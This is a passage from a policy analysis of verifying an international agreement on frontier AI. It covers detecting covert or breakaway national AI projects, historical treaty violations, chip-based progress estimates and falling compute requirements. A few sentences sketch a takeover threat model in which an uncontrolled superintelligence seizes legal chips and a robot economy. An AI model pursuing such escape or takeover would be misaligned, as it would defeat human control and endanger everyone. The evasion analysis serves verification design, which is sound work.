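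Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues say such programmes are simple and could start at short notice, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Harack, Trager and colleagues are the most sceptical. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they see severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a state could keep inspectors away from anyone who had witnessed a violation, or employ only loyal people from the start.

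The sceptics have the stronger argument when the violator is a powerful state, but probably not when it is a company. A government that wants to enforce the ban will usually protect an employee who reports a company, but an employee who reports the government itself may have to leave the country first. The sceptics' argument will also get stronger if AI takes over more of the research, because a project will then need fewer people. Baker and colleagues still expect a project to need some humans to lead it and to build and maintain its data centres.

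Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspect's cooperation by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China, which, as rivals, would have strong reasons to watch each other.

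An agency may not be able to use what it learns. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which a state that publishes its evidence may also reveal how it was obtained, and so lose an agent or a tapped line. The state may therefore know about a project for months before it is willing to persuade anyone else. In the timing model, these months count toward the detection time D.

Inspections on demand could prove a suspected violation. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include them, usually as "challenge inspections", and they need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues note that someone would first have to identify a suspicious site from satellite images or public information, which would be difficult if the site were well hidden. They therefore class both satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites as supplementary measures that a determined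 violator could evade even if inspectors did everything well.

This sounds more pessimistic than the results by size, in which satellites are the best method for large sites. The difference is mostly because the favourable results describe sites that nobody tried to hide, while Baker and colleagues have in mind a state determined to cheat. They add that satellites also help indirectly, because hiding a site from them takes extra work, and the people who do that work are further potential witnesses.

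### The weakest link

A violator can lie about what its declared chips are doing, use them for undeclared work, or build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational violator will pick whichever route is least likely to be detected, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports about declared work and 90 per cent of undeclared work in known data centres, but only 30 per cent of hidden sites. These figures average over 70 per cent, but a violator who knows them will build a hidden site and face only a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

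The rule is only approximate. A hidden site may cost so much more than a false report that a violator would choose the false report despite a higher risk of getting caught. A violator could also combine several small violations, each below the limit that inspectors check. Still, the rule implies that better cameras in declared data centres would add very little once the search for hidden sites is the weak point.

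Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verifying rules on data-centre computations. They judge that states couldn't do it today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They reach this judgement despite assuming conditions that make verification harder: developers can train across many sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work. Their plan involves inspecting and monitoring the hardware in each data centre so that it produces a tamper-proof record of its work. A jointly built data centre on neutral ground would then check these records without exposing anyone's secrets. They estimate that the work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification could start. For rules on AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

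All of this concerns data centres that inspectors know about. Hidden ones are hard to rule out. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can hardly prove that it has no secret team, even if it shows inspectors everything its declared teams do. The best substitute for proof is to account for as many chips as possible, which leaves fewer for a secret project. Power grid records could also expose gaps in a state's declaration, although states regard detailed maps of their grids as sensitive.

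The better a search is at finding hidden sites, the more reassuring it should be when it finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden site. If a search that would find such a site 70 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. If the search would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. With a search that weak, an honest country can't dispel its rival's suspicion, however many inspectors it admits.

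### Detection over several years

A modest chance of detection adds up if the search continues. If searchers have a 30 per cent chance of finding a project in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance that they find it within t years is

1 − 0.7ᵗ.

On this basis, a project that needed three years would have a 66 per cent chance of being detected, and one that needed ten years would have a 97 per cent chance.

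A shorter project is much more likely to finish before governments can stop it, partly because they have to detect it early enough to leave time for a response. In the earlier example, the project needs 18 months and governments need 9 months to act, so searchers have to find it within the first 9 months. If their chance of finding it is 30 per cent a year, their chance of finding it in time is only 23 per cent. If the same project needed ten years, they would have more than nine years to find it, and the chance would be 96 per cent. Slowing a secret project down may therefore do as much good as searching harder for it.

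The assumption of independence may not hold, though. The 30 per cent may reflect uncertainty about how well the violator has hidden the project, and another year of searching does not make a well-hidden project easier to find. If half of all secret projects are careless, with a 60 per cent chance of discovery each year, and the other half are never found, the chance of discovery in the first year is still 30 per cent. But the cumulative chance is only 47 per cent after three years, and it can never rise above 50. A project that has survived for three years is almost certainly one of the careful ones, and the chance of finding it in the fourth year is below 4 per cent.

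Real projects will fall somewhere between these two models. Any site could eventually be discovered, because staff quarrel, retire and emigrate, and people can re-examine old satellite images with better software. A project also becomes easier to see as it grows. But the chance of detection may be highest at the start, when the project has to move chips, equip a building and recruit staff. If searchers miss it then, the chance may fall in later years. The ten-year chance of detection is probably well below 97 per cent for a capable state, and not much below it for a private group that governments are looking for.

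Nobody has measured the 30 per cent either. No one has had to find a secret AI project under a treaty, so the nearest evidence comes from weapons programmes.

### Two programmes that stayed hidden

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three official custodians. The convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but gives nobody the right to inspect. Harack and colleagues say this is partly because the great powers believed secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Inspection would also have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology, since defensive and offensive work look much alike.

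Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed a vast weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Convincing evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, formerly one of the organisation's most senior managers, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

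Detection took about 14 years, counted from 1975, when the convention entered into force. A programme with a 30 per cent chance of exposure each year would have less than a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden that long, so the real annual chance was almost certainly much lower. The case also gives little reason to rely on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Even an average of 10,000 over 14 years would make 140,000 person-years, and at one disclosure per thousand person-years, about 140 people should have come forward. Many of the staff presumably didn't know what their work was for, and hardly any could travel abroad, but a state determined to hide an AI project could impose similar conditions.

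Iraq's case is different because inspectors were already in the country. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared nuclear material, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Through the 1980s Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit. The inspectors reported no violation. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers and they had help from a defector and foreign intelligence.

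The IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the agency's board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places outside its declared nuclear sites and let them take environmental samples. The protocol addressed the weakness Iraq had used, but it came after the failure and binds only the countries that accept it.

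These two famous failures were chosen because they bear on premise 2, so they don't give a rate of detection. There have also been successes, such as in 2009, when the American, British and French governments exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow while it was still under construction. But the record can also make detection look more common than it is, because it leaves out any programme that nobody ever discovered.

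The main lesson of Iraq also applies to AI, because inspectors can check every declared chip correctly and still miss a second programme, even one on the same campus. An AI agreement would therefore need something like the Additional Protocol from the first day. The Soviet case suggests that strong suspicion can last for a decade without proof, and that the proof may eventually come from one person.

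Other features of AI make the search easier. A biological weapons laboratory can be small, uses equipment that any vaccine maker might own, and can grow its dangerous material from a tiny sample. AI chips cannot be grown this way, and thousands of them give off heat for as long as they run. Searchers also have commercial satellite images and public shipping data that did not exist in the 1970s. A site the size of today's largest data centres would be much harder to hide than Biopreparat's laboratories.

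Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth across a wall and pick up particles left by uranium enrichment years earlier. AI inspectors would have no equivalent test, because training a model leaves no such residue in the building. If the chips and files are gone when they arrive, they may find only an empty hall with a large cooling system. They would need to arrive quickly or have other evidence of what the hall had contained.

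The greatest difference between a secret nuclear program and a secret AI project may be speed. Iraq had worked on enrichment for about nine years by 1991 and still had no bomb, so the world had time to discover the program. If a secret AI project needed only two or three years, inspectors as fast as those in Iraq would arrive long after it had finished.

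## How far a secret or breakaway project could get

Inspectors may need years to find a well-hidden project, so the danger depends largely on how long the project needs. Premise 3 of the argument is that a project could reach a catastrophic result with the resources it has. The AI Futures Project doubts this for secret projects. In one branch of its AI 2040 scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The group puts the chance of success below 10 per cent, because the project would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. A country that left the agreement openly could get much further, since it could use all its chips.

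### What moves a hidden project forward

A hidden project can do its own research and copy algorithms that leak from legal projects. How fast its own research goes depends on its computing power and how much its existing AI can help. The AI Futures Project treats computing power as a key driver of progress and designed Plan A partly to keep leaks small.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes a similar mechanism as an equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a whole country trying to catch up with a leader, and takes some of the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. For a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips, the equation simplifies to

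monthly progress = a × p(F) + k × (L − F).

F is the capability of the project's AI, and L is that of the best legal AI. The project's own research starts at speed a, which depends on its computing power, and p(F) is how much AI at level F speeds it up. Each month, leaks close a share k of the gap between L and F. Once the project catches up with the best legal AI, there is nothing left to copy, so leaks no longer add to its progress.

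Gan sets k at 10.6 per cent a month, a rate at which leaks alone would halve a gap in a little over six months. Gan chose this value, rather than measuring it, so that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. A hidden project would probably learn more slowly than an open national programme, because it couldn't send researchers to conferences or hire from rivals.

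Leaks can therefore bring a hidden project up to the legal frontier, L, but never past it. If all legal work stops, L stays where it is. Under Plan A, L keeps rising until the mid-2030s, when legal AI reaches about the level of the most gifted humans, and a hidden project can rise with it by copying. To get from there to superintelligence, the project would have to do its own research. It would also need enough chips to train and run whatever it had copied.

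### How long half a million chips would take

The scenario's world has 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. The total looks reasonable. In 2025, the same group predicted in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* that the stock would reach 100 million by December 2027 and grow 2.25 times a year, which would give 225 million by December 2028. At that rate, the roughly 22 million that existed at the end of 2025 would grow to about 250 million by the end of 2028.

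The covert project's 500,000 H100-equivalents are 0.25 per cent of 200 million. If the project used them all for research, it would have 0.5 per cent as much research computing power as everyone else combined.

One reader calculated that the covert project in the scenario would succeed in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that racing companies would have finished in about one. The answer depends on how much having fewer chips slows research. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with 0.5 per cent of the chips would need 200 years to do one year of the world's research. Gan assumes instead that a project has to quadruple its chips to double its pace, so the same work takes about 14 years, the square root of 200.

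The world's combined research may be the wrong comparison, though, because rival companies duplicate much of each other's work. The table therefore also compares the hidden project with a single leading company, assuming for illustration that the company uses 20 million H100-equivalents for research. It applies Gan's square-root assumption and leaves out leaks.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years to do one year of the world's research | Years to do one year of a leading company's research |
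|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32 | 14 |
| 500,000 | 14 | 6 |
| 1.5 million | 8 | 4 |
| 3 million | 6 | 3 |

The last row is 1.5 per cent of the world's stock, the share that Alexander discusses in *Introducing Plan A* when he says that a rival would need "somewhere north of a decade". If racing companies would have needed two more years to reach superintelligence, a project with 3 million H100-equivalents would take about 12 years if compared with the whole world, which fits his figure, but only about five if compared with one company. His estimate is plausible, but it depends on either using the whole-world comparison or assuming that working in secret adds some delay.

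The racing companies would also have kept adding chips, which the table ignores. If their computing power had doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, they would have done in a year the work that would take 17 months at their starting pace, and every figure in the table would rise by about 44 per cent.

A project that takes ten years also has to evade any detection methods developed during that time. Someone from the AI Futures Project says that by 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have better lie detectors and better ways to verify what AI systems are doing. The group thinks searchers would very likely find a project of that size even without these advances, but it is less sure of this.

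### The AI it starts with

The capability of AI when the deal begins matters even more than the number of hidden chips. In Gan's model, research goes ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human experts in every field as with the automated coder, given the same chips. A leading project at full speed would take 18 months to get from the automated coder to that level, with about 15 months spent on the first half of Gan's capability scale and three on the second.

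Suppose a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would need 12 years to cover the whole distance. If it started from the halfway point, it would have about a quarter of the research left and would finish in about three years. Saving as much time with hardware alone would take about 17 times as many chips. In this model, starting the deal 15 months later therefore helps a hidden project as much as multiplying its chips by 17. This result depends on Gan's assumption of a tenfold speed-up. With a smaller speed-up, the start date would matter less.

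Better AI also makes a hidden project easier to staff, because AI running on the project's chips would do the work of many researchers. These are good reasons for the AI Futures Project to worry much more about covert projects if the deal begins after the automated coder exists.

Companies report getting closer to that point. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the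 system completed successfully.

Outside evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and companies have released stronger models since.

Experts also disagree about what the trend means. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but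 considers it less clear how much automation would speed up improvements in AI's capabilities. The effect on speed matters more for a hidden project, because an AI that could write all the code would save the project little time if its experiments still had to wait for chips.

Nobody can know that the automated coder is a year away until it has arrived, so governments that wait for a clear sign will probably start later than the scenario assumes. If they then need a year or two to prepare the monitoring, they will start even later.

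### Disputes about the estimate

Leaks are the most serious problem for the estimate because algorithms, unlike chips, spread. Plan A tries to discourage new algorithms by making companies publish their research, so that no company could profit much from a discovery before its rivals. One of the planners has conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mostly on regulation rather than publication.

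Hidden projects can also use any discovery that is published. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company publishes promising early results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. The planners call this a potential "huge gift" to any covert project. After a quarrel, the American and Chinese leaders agree to ban the technique. The ban can keep legal companies from developing it further, but a hidden team can still read the paper and build on it.

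Some algorithms would help a small project less than others. A method may work only at very large scale, require particular hardware, or rely on a huge unpublished library of training exercises. One commenter on Plan A claims, without giving a source, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a project with half a million chips could read about most new methods but gain little from them.

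The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts the research itself. Reviewers would check that permitted training runs used no new methods, since these would be evidence of forbidden research. The commenter who wanted legal penalties for spreading AI research would also confine advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. But as someone replied, both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could secretly run it. Confining knowledge this way would do more to stop terrorists and small countries than to stop the two states best able to hide chips.

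Half a million chips may also be plenty for building something dangerous, if a project knows the right algorithms. One reader assumed that a human brain needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 performs. By that very rough measure, 500,000 H100-equivalents could match the processing of half a million brains. Not knowing the right algorithms would hold a project back, because finding them through experiment would take a great many chips. If a small team could find them with few experiments, the figures in the table would be far too high.

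Worn-out chips have the opposite effect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a hidden stock lost chips at a steady rate, with an average life of five years, the project's research would slow by a little under 10 per cent a year under Gan's square-root assumption. It could never do more than about ten years of research at its original pace, so a project that needed 14 such years would never finish, and one that needed six would take about nine. A project might do better by keeping some chips in reserve or smuggling in new ones, but new shipments would give inspectors another chance to find it.

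The same hidden project could matter more if everyone else had stopped. The group behind the scenario also sketches "Plan S", an indefinite halt. One member considers a version in which governments dismantle the chip industry, and imagines a covert project with 100,000 chips in 2040. Under Plan A, such a project would gain little advantage, because legal companies would have far better AI. Under Plan S, it might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient since 2030 and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had comparable AI.

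This objection mixes up two dangers, a rival who wants to dominate and a superintelligence that its makers can't control. Plan A's growing stock of legal chips helps against the rival, because a project's relative strength depends partly on its share of the world's chips, and others would have powerful AI of their own. The legal chips help much less against an uncontrolled superintelligence, unless the legal AI could contain it. The number of chips a project has determines how soon it builds a dangerous system, and adding chips to legal data centres doesn't delay that.

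A commenter who defends the dismantling plan replies that hidden AI would have to build its own large data centres and robot factories in a world without them, and people would notice. Under Plan A, it might take over a few per cent of the legal chips and connect itself to an existing robot economy. The commenter also thinks espionage would uncover a covert project more than 70 per cent of the time, and that governments serious enough to have destroyed their own chip factories would bomb it. These are one person's guesses, but the point about robots seems right.

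The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting because its chance of victory is low. A reader of the group's blog replies that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself for China, so China would benefit from signing the deal and cheating even if its covert project failed.

However, China would get most of that benefit by signing. Adding the covert project is worthwhile only if the expected gain from success outweighs the expected loss from being caught. Gan's model uses illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for getting caught, after which both countries race. With these numbers, cheating is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 68 per cent of the time. But if the payoff for getting caught were 2.45, only slightly less than for complying, a 7 per cent chance of success would be enough. A chance of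 success below 10 per cent therefore deters a country only if it expects to lose a good deal from the collapse of the agreement.

### Imitating a secret project

Governments could test some of these estimates by running a supervised imitation of a secret project. They would give a team about as many chips as they thought a rival could hide, limit it to published algorithms, and measure how fast it advanced. A finding that the team took a year to do what a racing company does in a month, for example, would give officials better evidence about R, the time a project still needs, than a model can. They would also learn which published discoveries helped the team most and could restrict similar research in future.

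An imitation that succeeded would build what the agreement forbids. Even a partial success might produce the efficient algorithms that hidden projects lack, and these could leak. If one country ran the imitation alone, its rival might reasonably suspect it was a real project with an official excuse. Running it jointly would remove that suspicion but give both governments the results.

If a supervised team imitated a secret project and failed, that would be fairly weak evidence that a real project would fail, because a real one might have better researchers or better luck. But the supervised team might also advance faster than a real project, because it would not have to hide.

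A safer version would repeat past progress. A team could receive the algorithms known in 2024 and a small stock of chips, and try to match a model from 2026. The team would create nothing new, so it would have nothing dangerous to leak. But researchers can't forget which ideas worked, so they would probably finish much sooner than people working on unsolved problems. This version could still show how much a chip shortage slows a team, which is the least certain number behind the table.

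### When a country breaks out

A hidden project has few chips but, if it hides well, plenty of time. A country that breaks out can use every chip on its territory, but other countries know about it from the start. Suppose a country had 20 million H100-equivalents in legal data centres and 500,000 in secret ones. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, research that would take the secret chips 12 years would take the legal ones about two. If the legal stock had quadrupled before the country broke out, the same research would take about one year.

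Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A concerns how quickly owners could redirect their legal chips if the rules collapsed. The chips would already be in working data centres with power, cooling and trained staff. The AI Futures Project's list of further work for *Plan A* includes a version of the scenario that would answer this objection.

In Gan's model, a trailing country that breaks a pause catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. Both countries pause their work on more capable AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower then resumes at full speed while the leader stays paused. The follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two years, even though the gap in capability has not changed. After two years, its computing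 power has grown 16-fold and its own research runs four times as fast, but the progress it makes by copying the leader does not speed up.

Gan assumes the follower resumes in secret but has the computing power of an entire national programme, so the figures fit an open breakout at least as well. In the earlier illustration, governments needed nine months to agree on a response and carry it out. They would be in time to stop a country that broke out at the start of Gan's pause, but slightly too late to stop one that waited a year.

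The shrinking window also makes the agreement harder to keep in force, because each country must pay for more monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay until month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in just under seven months. If monitoring cost half as much, they would be willing until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they would never sign. Plan A's pause, by comparison, is supposed to last five years. Gan presents these dates as illustrations rather than forecasts, and says that the values assigned to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

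A project that overtakes a paused rival may still lose the race. In Gan's model, if the follower resumes work at the start of the pause and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower pulls ahead. But the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6, because once the follower is ahead it has nobody to copy, and its own research is much slower. A breakout would therefore give the follower a decisive advantage only if it could make use of a temporary lead. But if the main danger is that people lose control of AI, it hardly matters who builds it first, and a breakout that restarts the race could be catastrophic for both.

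The agreement could also collapse without anyone planning a breakout. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's authors estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. A government might leave because of a war, an election or a dispute unrelated to AI, and both sides would then own many more chips than when they signed.

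### Capping chips or capping research

A regime that capped chips instead of research would leave a secret or breakaway project less to build on. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that limiting capabilities mainly through computing power would be easier to enforce than its own version of Plan A. One supporter of this approach thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even while algorithms kept improving. The defender of dismantling the chip industry guesses that if a deal collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, which would give them time to negotiate a new deal.

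A cap on research needs regulators who can tell a dangerous discovery from a harmless one. The same commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics slowly realise that the data has also made the AI more intelligent. By the time American regulators start talking to Indian regulators, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubts that such rules could slow progress by more than half.

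Monitoring could make a research cap stricter than this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some for finding covert projects and others for checking declared organisations, declared chips and the spread of knowledge. Even so, to enforce a limit on research, inspectors have to understand what people are doing with their hardware, rather than mostly counting it as they would for a limit on chips.

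The Institute for Progress has proposed a milder limit on research. If automated AI research passed a set threshold, governments would encourage companies to move chips and staff into deploying existing AI or making further automation safer. Companies and their customers would keep most of the benefits of current AI, which should make the policy easier to accept. Davidson's objection still applies, because a company that can move its chips out of risky research in a month can presumably move them back just as quickly.

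Capping chips reduces what people can do with legal AI. It also stops legal projects from gaining a hardware advantage over a hidden one, which could still use better algorithms if these keep being developed in public. A government that mainly fears secret projects therefore has some reason to prefer Plan A's approach, while one that mainly fears a collapse should prefer fewer chips.

Going by the AI Futures Project's own estimates, the collapse of the deal appears to be a greater danger than a covert project. It gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and the deal nearly an even chance of failing or weakening badly within ten years. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a weakened deal might recover and a collapsed one need not end in disaster. But the first figure depends on governments carrying out the plan's policies competently, and even a government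 that follows all of them will still have a large stock of legal chips when the agreement ends.

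## Why the computing power needed keeps falling

An agreement on AI can fail even if nobody leaves it. It limits chips or arithmetic operations, but the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling for as long as researchers have measured it. A limit that excludes dangerous models when governments sign the agreement may permit them a few years later. A hidden stock of chips that was too small to train such a model may become sufficient, even if nobody adds to it. In the timing model, R gets shorter for every project, including those that have not started.

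### Estimates of the fall

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a capability and compare how much computing power people needed to reach it in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

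For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a formula that relates a model's error in predicting text to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

L is the error, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the amount of data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The paper treats better methods as if they made the model and the data larger each year. It multiplies N by e^(gt) and D by e^(ht), where t is the number of years since a reference date and g and h are yearly growth rates. The number of operations needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the computing power needed for the same error falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. The paper estimates this factor at about 3, based on models released between 2012 and 2023.

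Later estimates are higher. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing many models and tests on a single scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Its main method gives a roughly sixfold fall each year in the computing power needed, with a range of 2 to 50 times across families of models.

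The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. For each of twelve levels of capability, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the lines Scher trusted more falls by a factor of nearly 60 a year.

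If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 / ln r years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 |

After the computing power needed falls a hundredfold, a project could do with 100 H100s what once took 10,000. It could move from a site that satellites can probably find to one that looks like any other small commercial building. A fall of that size would take four years and a few months at the lowest rate in the table, and about 13 months at the highest.

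### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the difference comes from what the studies count. The estimate of 3 covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. This is how they produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The newer estimates include some of the gains from post-training. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from 2026, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much training to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests.

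In addition, the MIRI estimate measures only how quickly developers match a result that somebody else has already reached, not progress in general. This is easier than reaching the result first, because followers know that it is possible and can often train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent of the computing power. The usual calculation counts only the 3 per cent and leaves out the computing power used to train the original.

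If governments stop AI development before anybody has built a dangerous model, a hidden project has no such model to learn from. It has to work out how to build one itself, so the lower rates are probably the better guide. If they stop development afterwards, and the hidden project has a copy of the dangerous model or of its answers, it only has to catch up, and the rate might be 16 times a year or more. A late ban therefore starts with a smaller margin and may lose it faster.

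The individual MIRI results vary widely. The computing power needed fell by a factor of about 2 a year at one level of capability and 30,000 a year at another. A critic in the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and suspected that two very inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high figures. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this and agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, but still thought the MIRI figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests. Scher's overall guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

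Statistical choices make a large difference to the other estimates too. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* says the result depends on the test and score chosen. If the score is hard to reach, early models would have needed a vast amount of computing power to achieve it, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement. The *Rosetta Stone* team got about 10 and 20 times a year from two alternative methods. The newsletter post's author, who contributed to several of the estimates, reports a criticism that one of them assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time, and that the true rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower. The author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

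Other evidence supports lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of about 3 or 4 times a year, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The newsletter post compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model trained with the same amount of computing power. The newer model does much better on a standard test of knowledge, which suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

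There is also some evidence that small projects gain less from better methods than large ones do. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 10²³ operations gives modern methods an advantage of more than 20,000 times, mostly from two changes. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest experiment used about 10¹⁸ operations. But if the pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models with a few good ideas, and a project with few chips can't fully benefit from it.

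The newsletter post also suggests that most of the gains probably come from better training data. It argues that algorithms alone are unlikely to have improved a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, as a rate of 10 times a year over nearly six years would imply, because the two models are fairly similar in design. Good data may help a small project more than a design that only works at scale would.

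For a ban that comes before any dangerous model exists, it seems reasonable to assume that the computing power needed will fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, provided research continues at its present pace. Scher and colleagues used a factor of 3 in their draft treaty of November 2025. A month later, Scher expected a factor of 20 for catching up with existing models, which would shorten the time for a hundredfold fall from 4.2 years to 1.5.

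### Limits on training runs

The MIRI draft has the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, of the four proposals with a strict limit on training runs that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both set it at 10²⁷ and require a licence above 10²⁵.

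Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, so the table uses an illustrative figure of 10²⁷ with today's methods. For each limit, it shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach it, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, and how many years it would be before better methods brought such a model under the limit.

| Strict limit | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | At 3 times a year | At 6 | At 16 | At 60 |
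|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 6.3 years | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 4.2 years | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposals with the two higher limits would also restrict the speed of data centres. Miotti and colleagues would forbid data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is about 10,000 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre would allow ten times that speed. A data centre at Miotti's limit would in practice need about eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so in the early years the speed rule would be the main constraint on training. After a hundredfold improvement in methods, the same data centre could train an equally capable model in a month.

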